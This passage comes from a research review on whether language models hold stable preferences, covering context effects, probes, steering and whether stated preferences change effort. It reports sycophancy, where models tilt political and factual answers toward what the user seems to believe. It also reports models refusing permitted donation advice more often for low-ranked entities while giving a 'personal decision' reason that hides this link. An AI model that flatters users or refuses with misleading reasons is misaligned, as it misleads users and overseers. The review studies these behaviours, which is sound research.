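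A claim that a preference depends on context has to meet three conditions, or it could fit any set of choices. In the woman's case, we should be able to name the feature that matters, being at work, before we look at her choices. The pattern should also hold for clothes we haven't asked about, so that at work she picks leather shoes over trainers, for example. And her choices should stay the same when we change only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether a friend asks her by phone or by text.

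Even if she meets all three, there are two ways to describe her preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain choices by the properties of the options that matter to the person choosing. The context may change which properties matter, so that she cares about comfort at home and about looking competent at work. Or she may care about a property that refers to the context, such as whether the clothes suit the occasion. She then has one preference, to be suitably dressed, which leads to different choices in different places.

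### Films to like and films to recommend

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw asked eight models to choose between films, giving only the titles and years. Of the 200 films, 80 were only on a list of critics' favourites, 80 were only on a list of the biggest box-office earners, and 40 were on both. Each model made 20,000 choices at temperature zero, with the two films in random order. The researchers then gave each film a strength, so that a film with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times in four. All eight models favoured the critics' films, choosing them over the big earners in 66 to 88 per cent of direct contests.

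They also compared four wordings with the four larger models. Three asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. The fourth asked which film it would recommend to a general audience. Each wording produced one ranking per model, based on 4,000 choices.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same wording, separate runs (all eight models) | 0.83 to 0.93 |
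| Different wordings about the model's own judgement (four models) | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Own judgement and recommendation (four models) | 0.26 to 0.31 |

Each run used a new selection of pairs, so the first row shows how much a ranking changes even when the question stays the same. Replacing "prefer" with "like more" changed the rankings only slightly more than rerunning the experiment did. Asking for a recommendation changed them much more, as Jee and Shaw had expected.

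These results meet the condition about surface changes for the model's own judgement, but we don't know whether they meet it for recommendations. Jee and Shaw used only one recommendation wording, so an unstable ranking could explain part of the low correlation. They also predicted that the rankings would diverge, but not which films would rise. A stricter test would look for a rule in half of the films, such as famous films ranking higher in recommendations, and check it on the other half.

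The two rankings also answer different questions. Someone who loves *Pather Panchali* might recommend *Spirited Away* to a mixed audience without any change of taste. We would expect a model that understands the two questions to distinguish them, whether or not it has a taste in films. The models' own-judgement rankings may come from reviews. In the researchers' full statistical model, a film's average user rating on the website IMDb was the best predictor of its strength. A person who had read thousands of reviews and never enjoyed a film could produce a similar ranking. Jee and Shaw make no claim about inner dispositions.

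### The same choice in different kinds of writing

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* keeps the choice the same and changes the task around it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or gave them no such task. The models chose between pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions, such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy.

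For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested whether paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature altered its choices. Changing the task significantly altered them in 22 of 60 tests (37 per cent), paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. At the 5 per cent threshold they used, chance alone would produce about as many significant results as they found for temperature, and often as many as they found for paraphrasing. The model's choices therefore changed with the task but were stable when only the wording or temperature changed.

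All five models shifted towards countries in the Global South when writing a video blog, and towards the Global North when they had no task. The researchers hadn't predicted this direction, so the next step would be to test it on countries outside the original 15. They also fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had. The rankings under different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, but the rate at which a model traded money for human lives typically varied by a factor of 1.9.

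Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what users expected. A script for a video blog is written in the user's voice, so a model may choose what a video blogger would probably say.

### Political vocabulary and premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues tested whether a model's answer shifts towards the political slant of the question, an effect they call ideological mimicry. They registered their predictions before collecting data. They gave ten models questions on ten subjects, including gun control, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, set in the United States, Britain and Australia where the subject applied.

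To test vocabulary, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms. One question asks whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other refers to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". To test premises, they wrote separate questions based on opposing claims, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and that immigration lowers wages. Models answered on a five-point scale or in up to 50 words of text. Three of the ten models scored the texts on the same scale, without being told which model had written them. The table shows how much further towards one side, in points, a model's answers were when the question favoured that side.

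| Models and format | Vocabulary | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| All models and formats, average | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Seven open models, five-point scale | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.37 to 1.26 |
| Seven open models, written answers | 0.27 to 0.92 | 1.02 to 2.21 |
| Three closed models, five-point scale | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| Three closed models, written answers | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Every model moved in the predicted direction in both formats. Changing the vocabulary made the open models switch sides in 16.9 per cent of pairs and the closed models in 4.2 per cent. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs on the five-point scale, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 per cent.

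The vocabulary results meet two of the conditions. The researchers named the feature and the direction in advance, and the pattern recurred across subjects, though it was much stronger for Gaza (1.10 points) than for immigration (0.28). They did not include pairs that differed only in neutral words, so some of the reversals might have happened with any rewording. But rewording alone would not explain why the answers consistently moved towards the side whose terms the question used.

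The premise results are weaker evidence, even though the effects are larger. The measure treats a model as steady only if it rejects one side's claims exactly as firmly as it accepts the other's. On the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, the open models gave one side's statements an average of 4.29 and the other side's 2.47. On average, then, they favoured the same side both times, but they rejected the opposing statements less firmly than they accepted the others, and this alone produces a gap of 0.76. In about a fifth of cases they agreed with both sides' statements, which accounted for 38 per cent of the gap. In the written format, a question might ask *how* immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive, so a model that simply explained this would seem to support immigration. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast on the five-point scale can't establish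 a change in policy preference.

### Is the model agreeing with the user?

A loaded term in a question about military aid to Ukraine suggests what the person asking thinks, but doesn't change what the aid would do. A model might therefore give different people different answers because it has one constant aim, to agree with the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It would resemble the woman's single preference for being suitably dressed.

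Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also added a short biography of the user to otherwise identical survey questions. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, varied one sentence about the person asking. They gave six models the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, and counted how often a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

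| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No description | 70 to 77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85 to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14 to 43% |

When the person claimed to be a university researcher, the results stayed within five points of those with no description. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time with no description, 87 per cent for the progressive and 19 per cent for the conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left-leaning answers in many earlier tests partly reflect agreement with an imagined liberal researcher.

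The large swing for conservatives is strong evidence that these answers depend on who asks. The evidence about the imagined researcher is weaker, because the models had to say what the person wanted to hear and give their own answer in the same reply. They may have assumed that the person wanted the answer the models thought was right. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. But they measured each move from the model's starting point, so models that started further left would tend to move further even if their final positions had nothing to do with where they began.

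If models were only trying to agree with the user, the user's own opinion should affect their answers more than the user's political group. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy, and told them the user's political group, the user's opinion, both or neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The researchers measured how much further right each model's comments scored for a right-wing user than for a left-wing one.

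The models that responded most to the group tended to respond least to the opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Llama 3.3 70B moved 10.3 points toward the opinion and 4.6 toward the group. Kimi K2.5 moved 15.8 points toward the group but 5.2 points away from the opinion. When a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right.

Kimi's behaviour looks more like writing what conservatives usually say than agreeing with this particular conservative. However, the prompt described the group in a section labelled as context about the user, which the model could have taken as a request for comments suited to that group. The judges also agreed less on comments written with both pieces of information, so the exact figures for conflicting cases are uncertain.

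On factual questions, moving towards the user's answer can be a way of taking evidence into account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models questions they had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from an apparently reliable source. In a separate test, it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The models were thus responding to the claim itself, and showed little sign of seeking the user's approval.

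This explanation applies only partly to questions of value. A textbook gives someone good reason to change their mind about a boiling point, but it is less clear that a stranger's opinion on abortion should change their own.

### How to separate the explanations

Shapira and colleagues varied who made a claim and who would see the answer. Researchers could do the same with political questions and also vary the facts of the case. They would first find prompts across which a model's answers shift, then change one thing at a time.

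| Change to the prompt | If the model aims to agree with the user | If its preference depends on the situation | If it imitates the politics of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has one side's vocabulary but the other side's opinion | It follows the opinion | Its answer stays the same | Both influence the answer |
| The user reports the opinion as somebody else's | The shift disappears | Its answer stays the same | The shift remains |
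| The user will not see the answer | The shift shrinks | Its answer stays the same | The shift remains |
| The facts change, but the user's opinion and vocabulary do not | Its answer stays the same | Its answer shifts as the facts would lead us to expect | Its answer hardly changes |

The town deciding whether to tax the rich could illustrate the last row. A model that favours the tax in a deficit and opposes it in a surplus should do so for progressive and conservative users alike. It should also respond similarly to a deficit in the parks budget, and its answer shouldn't depend on whether the prompt says "deficit" or "shortfall".

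A model could also agree with users out of habit. If it kept agreeing in private, as Shapira and colleagues' models did on factual questions, that would be evidence against its trying to please the user, but it could still have a trained tendency to repeat the user's view. The explanation may also differ between models, since Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5 behaved so differently. Under either explanation, an answer that depends on the user's politics is weak evidence of what the model itself prefers on tax or immigration, unless we accept the reply that each conversation is a separate agent.

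### Why option order is different

A model that always picks the first option doesn't show a preference for higher taxes when that option comes first. One can name the feature in advance, and the pattern often recurs on new questions, but order fails the third condition because reversing the options changes neither the question nor what happens if the model picks one of them. Being at the office changes what a suit does for the woman, because her colleagues will see it, but mentioning the suit first doesn't. If order could count as a relevant context, so could a typing error, and no surface changes would be left for testing whether a model has a preference.

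The same argument doesn't apply to every prompt change that alters a model's answers. The role effects in Khan and colleagues' hiring test might show a preference that depends on context, since a manager and a career coach have different reasons for favouring a letter.

A model that picks the first option has a stable disposition, but the disposition is the same whether the options are taxes, films or human lives, so it reveals nothing about the model's preferences among them. It usually isn't a strong preference for first place either. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car in both orders, and its choice depended on position only when the sum was $3,000. Similarly, a woman who takes the top shirt from a pile when she likes them all equally doesn't prefer whichever shirt is on top.

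The order of the options could legitimately affect a model's answer if it carried information. People sometimes mention their preferred option first, and a model might have learned to treat the order as a hint about what the user wants. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a computer had shuffled the options. If the model still favoured the first one, it would be responding to position alone.

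## Do internal representations stay stable when the answers vary?

A model's answer doesn't show whether the model has no preference or a slight one that the prompt's wording overrode. Researchers who have the model's weights can also record the activations that lead to each answer. If the model gives opposite answers to two wordings of a question about tax, the activations might show the same leaning both times, with the difference arising only in the last steps before the answer, or they might show that the leaning itself changed.

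A standing desire would have to be encoded in the weights, so one sign of it would be a tendency that the weights produce in every conversation, however the prompt is worded.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple formula that turns the activations for one token at one layer, a list of often several thousand numbers, into a score. Researchers run the model on many examples for which they already know the right score, such as tasks whose utility they have worked out from the model's choices. A computer then searches for the weights *w* that best predict those scores from the activations *x*:

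$$\text{score}=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n$$

Suppose there were only three activations, *b* was zero and the best weights were 0.5, −1 and 2. If the activations were (2, 1, 1) for writing a poem and (2, 2, 0) for sorting a list, writing the poem would score 2 and sorting the list would score −1, so the probe would predict that the model prefers writing the poem.

The three weights also define the direction in the space of possible activations that raises the score fastest. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 0.8 times the weights to the activations for sorting a list gives (2.4, 1.2, 1.6), which scores 3.2. If the model now chooses the list, later parts of the network must respond to that direction. If it still chooses the poem, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use.

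If a model has a stable value even though its answers vary, a probe trained on its activations for one kind of prompt should predict its choices on another kind. The score the probe gives an option should stay about the same when only the wording changes, and changing the activations to raise or lower that score should change what the model picks.

A model could use the same internal direction to represent "how good this option is" in every conversation and still place the same option at different points along it. In the same way, a thermometer works identically in January and July but shows different temperatures.

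### Predicting choices from activations

Mazeika and colleagues showed models one outcome at a time, such as receiving a kayak, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the utilities they had fitted to the models' forced choices. The probes predicted choices better in deeper layers and in larger models. In the larger models, their accuracy came close to that of the fitted utilities.

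The researchers recorded the model's activations without showing it a pair of options, so an option's position couldn't affect its score. But a probe with thousands of weights can memorize 500 utilities individually, so its accuracy is much more informative on outcomes outside its training set. Mazeika and colleagues also didn't steer the models along the probes' directions, so it's unclear whether the models use those directions.

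Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran both checks. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks. On 1,000 other tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87.

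A probe could predict the models' choices well by recognising kinds of task instead of how much the models favour them. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, which turns text into numbers that summarise its content. This probe predicted the choices less accurately than the original, especially on topics that weren't in its training data.

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the tokens that described one task and subtracting it from those that described the other. Depending on the steering strength, Gemma chose the promoted task between 1 and 99 per cent of the time. The strongest steering was only 6 per cent of the average size of the activations, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose that maximum after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory. The same methods had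 no comparable effect on Qwen, although its probe was more accurate than Gemma's.

### Scores that move with the persona

The probe's scores changed when the prompt gave the model different tastes. When Gilg and colleagues added "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the changes in the scores of tasks about cheese correlated with the changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. In another test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the character found talks on AI either fascinating or dull. The task on that subject had the largest score change among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

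They also told the models to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. By default, replies fulfilling harmless requests scored 4.52 points higher on Gemma than those fulfilling harmful ones. Under the Kross prompt, the harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher. The probe on the text encoder scored the harmless replies higher in both cases. On Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

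Gilg and colleagues measured separate utilities for Kross and five other characters, including a mathematician and a slacker. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default Assistant's. A probe that could only predict the Assistant's preferences should therefore do worse than chance on Kross, but the Assistant's probe predicted his utilities with a correlation of 0.24. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the choices of every character they tested, and could even make Kross pick a helpful task.

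The characters' internal representations of how much they favour a task seem to overlap only partly. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one non-Assistant character to another, its scores correlated on average at 0.43 with the new character's utilities and at 0.67 with those of the original character. So a probe trained on the slacker would still tend to give easy tasks higher scores when the model was playing the mathematician.

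Probes transferred even less well when Gilg and colleagues changed Qwen's weights by training it to be a sadist. The original model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the original model's utilities. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the original model's probe did transfer to versions that other researchers had trained to have different characters. Model size or the training method could explain the different results.

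### A political direction that follows the speaker

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in models' internal representations that runs from liberal to conservative. They prompted three chat models, each with seven billion weights, to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, and trained probes to predict a score for how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians not used in training, the best probe's predictions in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

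The models might have memorised the politicians' scores, which are public. But the same probes, without further training, also ranked 400 news outlets from left to right when the models wrote in those outlets' names. These rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.80. Steering also worked, though less reliably than on Gemma's choices of task. The researchers had the models write statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, while pushing the activations in one direction or the other. The strength of the push correlated with the slant of the text at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

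These probes detect the political slant of the text the model is writing. When Mistral wrote an essay on both sides of the immigration debate, the probe scores leaned liberal in the passage on immigration's benefits and conservative in the passage on its problems. This shift probably doesn't reflect a change in Mistral's own views.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets such findings as evidence that models map a context, including a description of a person, to beliefs plausible in that context. This fits the sampling account well, since the direction could represent part of what the model infers about an author. Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that single-axis measures can confuse distinct political concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

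### What could explain answers that differ by language?

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that, in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were similar across seven languages. Both results come from the models' answers, so they can't show where in the network a difference arises.

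A model might represent each side of a dispute the same way in Arabic and English and differ only in which side it writes for, or it might have learned separate associations from different texts in each language. To test this, one could train a probe on the model's choices in English and apply it to the same questions in Arabic. If the probe predicted the Arabic choices, including those that differ from the English ones, the two languages would share a direction but give the options different scores. If it kept predicting the English choices, the model would have a similar leaning in both languages, and something else would be changing its Arabic answers. If it predicted neither, the languages might not share a direction.

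### Information that a model has but doesn't use

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3 4B chooses between short-term and long-term options, such as troubleshooting and developing an organisation's skills. A probe on layer 26 of 36 distinguished the two kinds of option with 99.2 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent with shuffled labels. Accuracy stayed above 95 per cent on a second set of questions, which named periods such as "this quarter" and "20 years".

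That representation is very stable, but it concerns what the options are. A person with no view on how an organisation should spend its time could sort them just as accurately.

The model's choices were much less orderly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3 4B $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and told it to choose whichever would bring the greatest benefit within a set period. When that period was between one and five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Although the model could tell short-term options from long-term ones almost perfectly, it still picked the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time, largely because it chose by the options' position.

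Twenty-nine other models took the same test. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the sum that would arrive in time in at least 95 per cent of cases, and the smaller Claude models seem to have relied on a simple rule that failed for longer periods. The probes and steering were used only on Qwen3 4B, so we don't know whether the models that chose well represent time differently or just make better use of a similar representation.

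The researchers picked Qwen3 4B partly because, with no deadline set, its choices were stable when they swapped the options. But they also suggest that these choices come from a rule that depends on position. Stability under one kind of swap is therefore weak evidence that the model has a preference about time.

Steering changed the model's choices. At the best setting, it multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing it to 77 per cent. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, but the probe was most accurate at layer 26. Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma, where steering worked best at layer 23 and the probe at layer 32.

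The best direction for steering can differ from the direction a probe finds, even within the same layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment. The best probe's direction was not the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, such as true and false statements. An accurate probe may therefore have found something that only correlates with what the model uses.

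### What does the score stand for?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe for truth might instead track what experts widely believe, because the two labels would agree on nearly every training example. The same problem arises for preferences. Developers train assistants to favour what decent people approve of, so what the model favours, what good people would approve of and what people expect it to answer will coincide on most ordinary tasks. Only cases where these differ can show which one the probe has found.

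The Kross experiment is such a case. A score for what good people approve of should not rise for harmful replies just because the prompt describes a cruel character, but on Gemma it did. On Qwen the gap shrank without reversing, so part of the score may track something that doesn't depend on the character.

The probe may also track something broader than preference. According to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, a single direction mostly captures whether text is positive or negative in a range of models, and changing the activations along it affects what the models do. Gilg and colleagues' probe, trained only on choices between tasks, also scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma. The models may prefer stating truths, or the probe's direction may represent a general contrast between good and bad that covers pleasant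 words, true statements and attractive tasks. Steering can't distinguish these explanations, because pushing a task towards "good" in any of these senses could make the model choose it.

It is harder to rule out that the score tracks what the current character is supposed to choose. Gilg and colleagues argue against one simple version of this, that the direction makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If it did, steering should always have pushed Kross towards harmful tasks, but he chose whichever task the steering promoted. They allow that the direction might still change how much a task stands out, as drawing a box around a dish on a menu might lead more people to order it.

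Even if the score tracks how much the character favours a task, the model may not hold that preference. A barrister has to understand a client's interests in detail and act on them in court, but may drop them after work. Friedman and Duede similarly distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. In their view, probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and researchers have to see how behaviour changes across situations. They doubt that even perfect access to a model's internals would settle whether it has desires.

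Steering is a good reply to the objection that a model may not use the information a probe finds. It is a much weaker reply to the barrister objection, since changing a barrister's idea of what the client wants would also change what he or she argues in court.

### Which reading do these patterns support?

Suppose a model reverses its answer between two prompts, and researchers score the options under each prompt with a probe whose direction is known to affect the model's choices.

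| What happens to the scores | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| They stay the same | Noise: the leaning is stable, and something else changes the answer |
| They change with option order or synonyms, differently for each question | Absence: each prompt produces its own leaning |
| They change with a relevant feature of the situation, in a way that carries over to new options | Context-relative: the leaning depends on that feature |

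The scores need to come from the same place in each prompt. In Qwen3 4B, the direction that orders time periods from seconds to centuries reversed between different parts of the prompt, and became stable only where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A probe trained on one part could give reversed scores on another even if the model represented the periods in the same order.

Stable scores support the noise reading only if they measure how much the model favours an option. A probe that only detects which option is long-term, like the one on Qwen3 4B, would give stable scores even for a model with no preference between the options.

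Gilg and colleagues' results mostly fit the context-relative reading. The probe's scores followed the prompt's description of a character's tastes, even on tasks not used to train the probe, and changed along with the choices. Kim and colleagues' political scores likewise changed with the speaker. But in both experiments, the researchers changed who the model was supposed to be, so each character could have fixed preferences. If so, the prompt selects a character without changing that character's preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single underlying agent whose tastes influence every character, and found none. The Assistant's utilities explained the leftover pattern in the scores no better than the mathematician's did.

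Researchers could test the noise reading more directly by taking political questions on which an open model reverses its answer, as in the example that began this report, when the options swap places or "view" replaces "opinion". They could then compare the options' scores before and after the change. If the higher tax rate keeps a slightly higher score while the answer flips, the model has a weak but stable leaning that the wording overrides. If the scores flip too, the wording has changed the leaning itself, and averaging over many wordings would show whether any lasting tendency remains.

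A lasting preference is most likely to be found in the default Assistant. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to Gemma's prompt barely changed its ranking of tasks, and the utilities with and without that sentence had a correlation of 0.975. So the weights reliably produce much the same preferences when the prompt names no other character, but one sentence about Damien Kross replaces them.

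## Do a model's stated preferences affect what it does?

On the most widely held theory of desire, wanting something includes being disposed to act for it. A person who wants giant pandas to survive may give money or stay up late to finish a fundraising letter, as well as choosing pandas on a questionnaire. Similarly, if a model has a standing desire, that desire should produce a consistent ranking of outcomes and also affect what the model does when nobody is asking it to compare them.

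### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, write better when good writing would bring about something they rank highly. Following Mazeika and colleagues, they first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and policy proposals. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every area. DeepSeek, for example, ranked saving 60 Kenyans at the top of the countries list and saving one Russian at the bottom.

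The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, that a sponsor would fund if the model's text won. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two texts without seeing the promise, and could call a tie. Several further comparisons used the same tasks and judges.

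| Difference between the two prompts | Text expected to win | How often it won, leaving out ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| High-ranked outcome, or healthcare at a children's hospital | High-ranked | 48.6% (45.7 to 51.4) |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | World-class | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
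| A plea for maximum effort, or no plea | Plea | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful (expected to lose) | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome did so in none. Any average benefit from a preferred outcome is probably no more than about four percentage points above chance, compared with 27 for the plea. In the main experiment, the judges called a tie on more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. A promise to save 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

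These models' stable rankings fit the noise reading of their choices. But the rankings could be stable dispositions to answer comparison questions in certain ways, with no desire behind them. This would be an unusual form of the absence reading, since the answers would still be orderly.

### Is a promise in a prompt a fair test?

The sponsor and the promised benefit to pandas were fictional. In the discussion of Ackerman's post about the study, *do llms have desires*, one reader suggested that the models could probably tell. Ackerman replied that the models accepted the promise in their written reasoning much more often than they doubted it, and that harmful outcomes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt.

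The harmful outcomes included funding research into weapons that target ethnic groups. Some models refused to write, and the researchers left those replies out. The remaining texts were worse, and the essays were about 15 words shorter. The models responded to the promised outcome, but they may not have believed it would happen. Developers train models to hold back around such material, so a model might write less whether or not it took the sponsor seriously. Responding to a plea for effort doesn't require believing in a sponsor either. None of the comparisons shows that promising something good can improve a model's work in this setting.

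One could test whether a promised reward can affect essay quality by giving the model a goal in the prompt. For example, the prompt could say that the writer is a conservationist who cares above all about pandas, then promise either help for pandas or a new car park in return for a good essay. If the panda essays were better, promises could act as incentives, and the lack of effect from the models' own preferences would be stronger evidence that those preferences have little influence on what the models do. If they were no better, the format of the experiment might explain the lack of effect.

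The plea for effort improved the models' writing, so they weren't already writing as well as they could. But on standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, even a strong plea made no difference, and Ackerman concludes that models apparently do their best on those by default. Post-training rewards good answers whatever they are for, so a model may work equally hard for every cause and still prefer some causes to others. A salaried translator may take the same care over leaflets for a charity she loves and one she has never heard of, yet care which of them gets her savings. Zhou and Ackerman didn't run the test on people, so we don't know how much better a motivated person would write.

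The result still counts against the idea that a model's highly ranked outcomes work as rewards in ordinary writing tasks. It doesn't show that the models have no desires. The researchers also couldn't afford to test the most advanced models.

The one exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, where the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time. Ackerman traces this to the policy proposals, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low. They didn't write better for their favourite policies than in a competition with no stated outcome, so the small connection between ranking and effort seems to come from aversion.

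### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found a closer link between models' stated preferences and the advice they give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they tested five leading models from two companies, which they do not name. They asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 entities that a user could donate to. In separate conversations, they asked which of two entities the user should give to, and how to divide $100,000 among 36 of them. The models couldn't see their earlier answers, so they couldn't simply try to be consistent.

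The ranking from the advice on pairs correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking from the stated preferences, depending on the model. For the $100,000, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. This favours the noise reading over the absence reading, because one ranking accounts for the answers to several questions. It is weaker evidence that the models act on the ranking, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. The prompt for advice on pairs also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own view.

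The models often declined to give advice, so Slama and colleagues re-sent each prompt up to 100 times until they got a usable answer, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often for entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing. They almost always said the choice was a personal decision when refusing over the entities they ranked highest, but gave that reason in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals over those they ranked lowest. A user who got one of these refusals would have no way of knowing that it was related to the model's ranking.

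But the ranking may not cause the refusals. Training a model to be wary of controversial organisations could both lower their rank and make the model reluctant to discuss them. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, and suggest testing for a causal link by altering a model's activations.

They also tested whether preferences affect how well a model does a task. They gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, but the difference between the most and least preferred was under one percentage point. A third tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, but this was significant only on a smaller second set of questions. The other two showed no clear relationship. On web research and hacking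 challenges, no model did significantly better for entities it preferred, but those tests used only ten entities per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may override the preferences, in which case they could still matter where it is unclear what would help the user. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which are enough to produce consistent answers but not to give a model goals. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that planned ahead would act on its preferences.

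### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model doesn't experience a sponsor's donation, but it does have to carry out a task it has accepted, so Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, they offered a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three of the six tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

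To separate a dislike of tedium from a dislike of length, Wang and colleagues compared tasks that took the same number of tokens to complete. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant. They find this surprising because developers reward models for doing dull work.

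A model might choose the shorter list because it has learned to avoid errors, rather than because it dislikes tedium. A list of 160 conversions gives it 160 chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. Copying out a list would be just as dull but carry almost no risk of error, so offering the model a choice between copying 20 and 40 lines could distinguish the two explanations.

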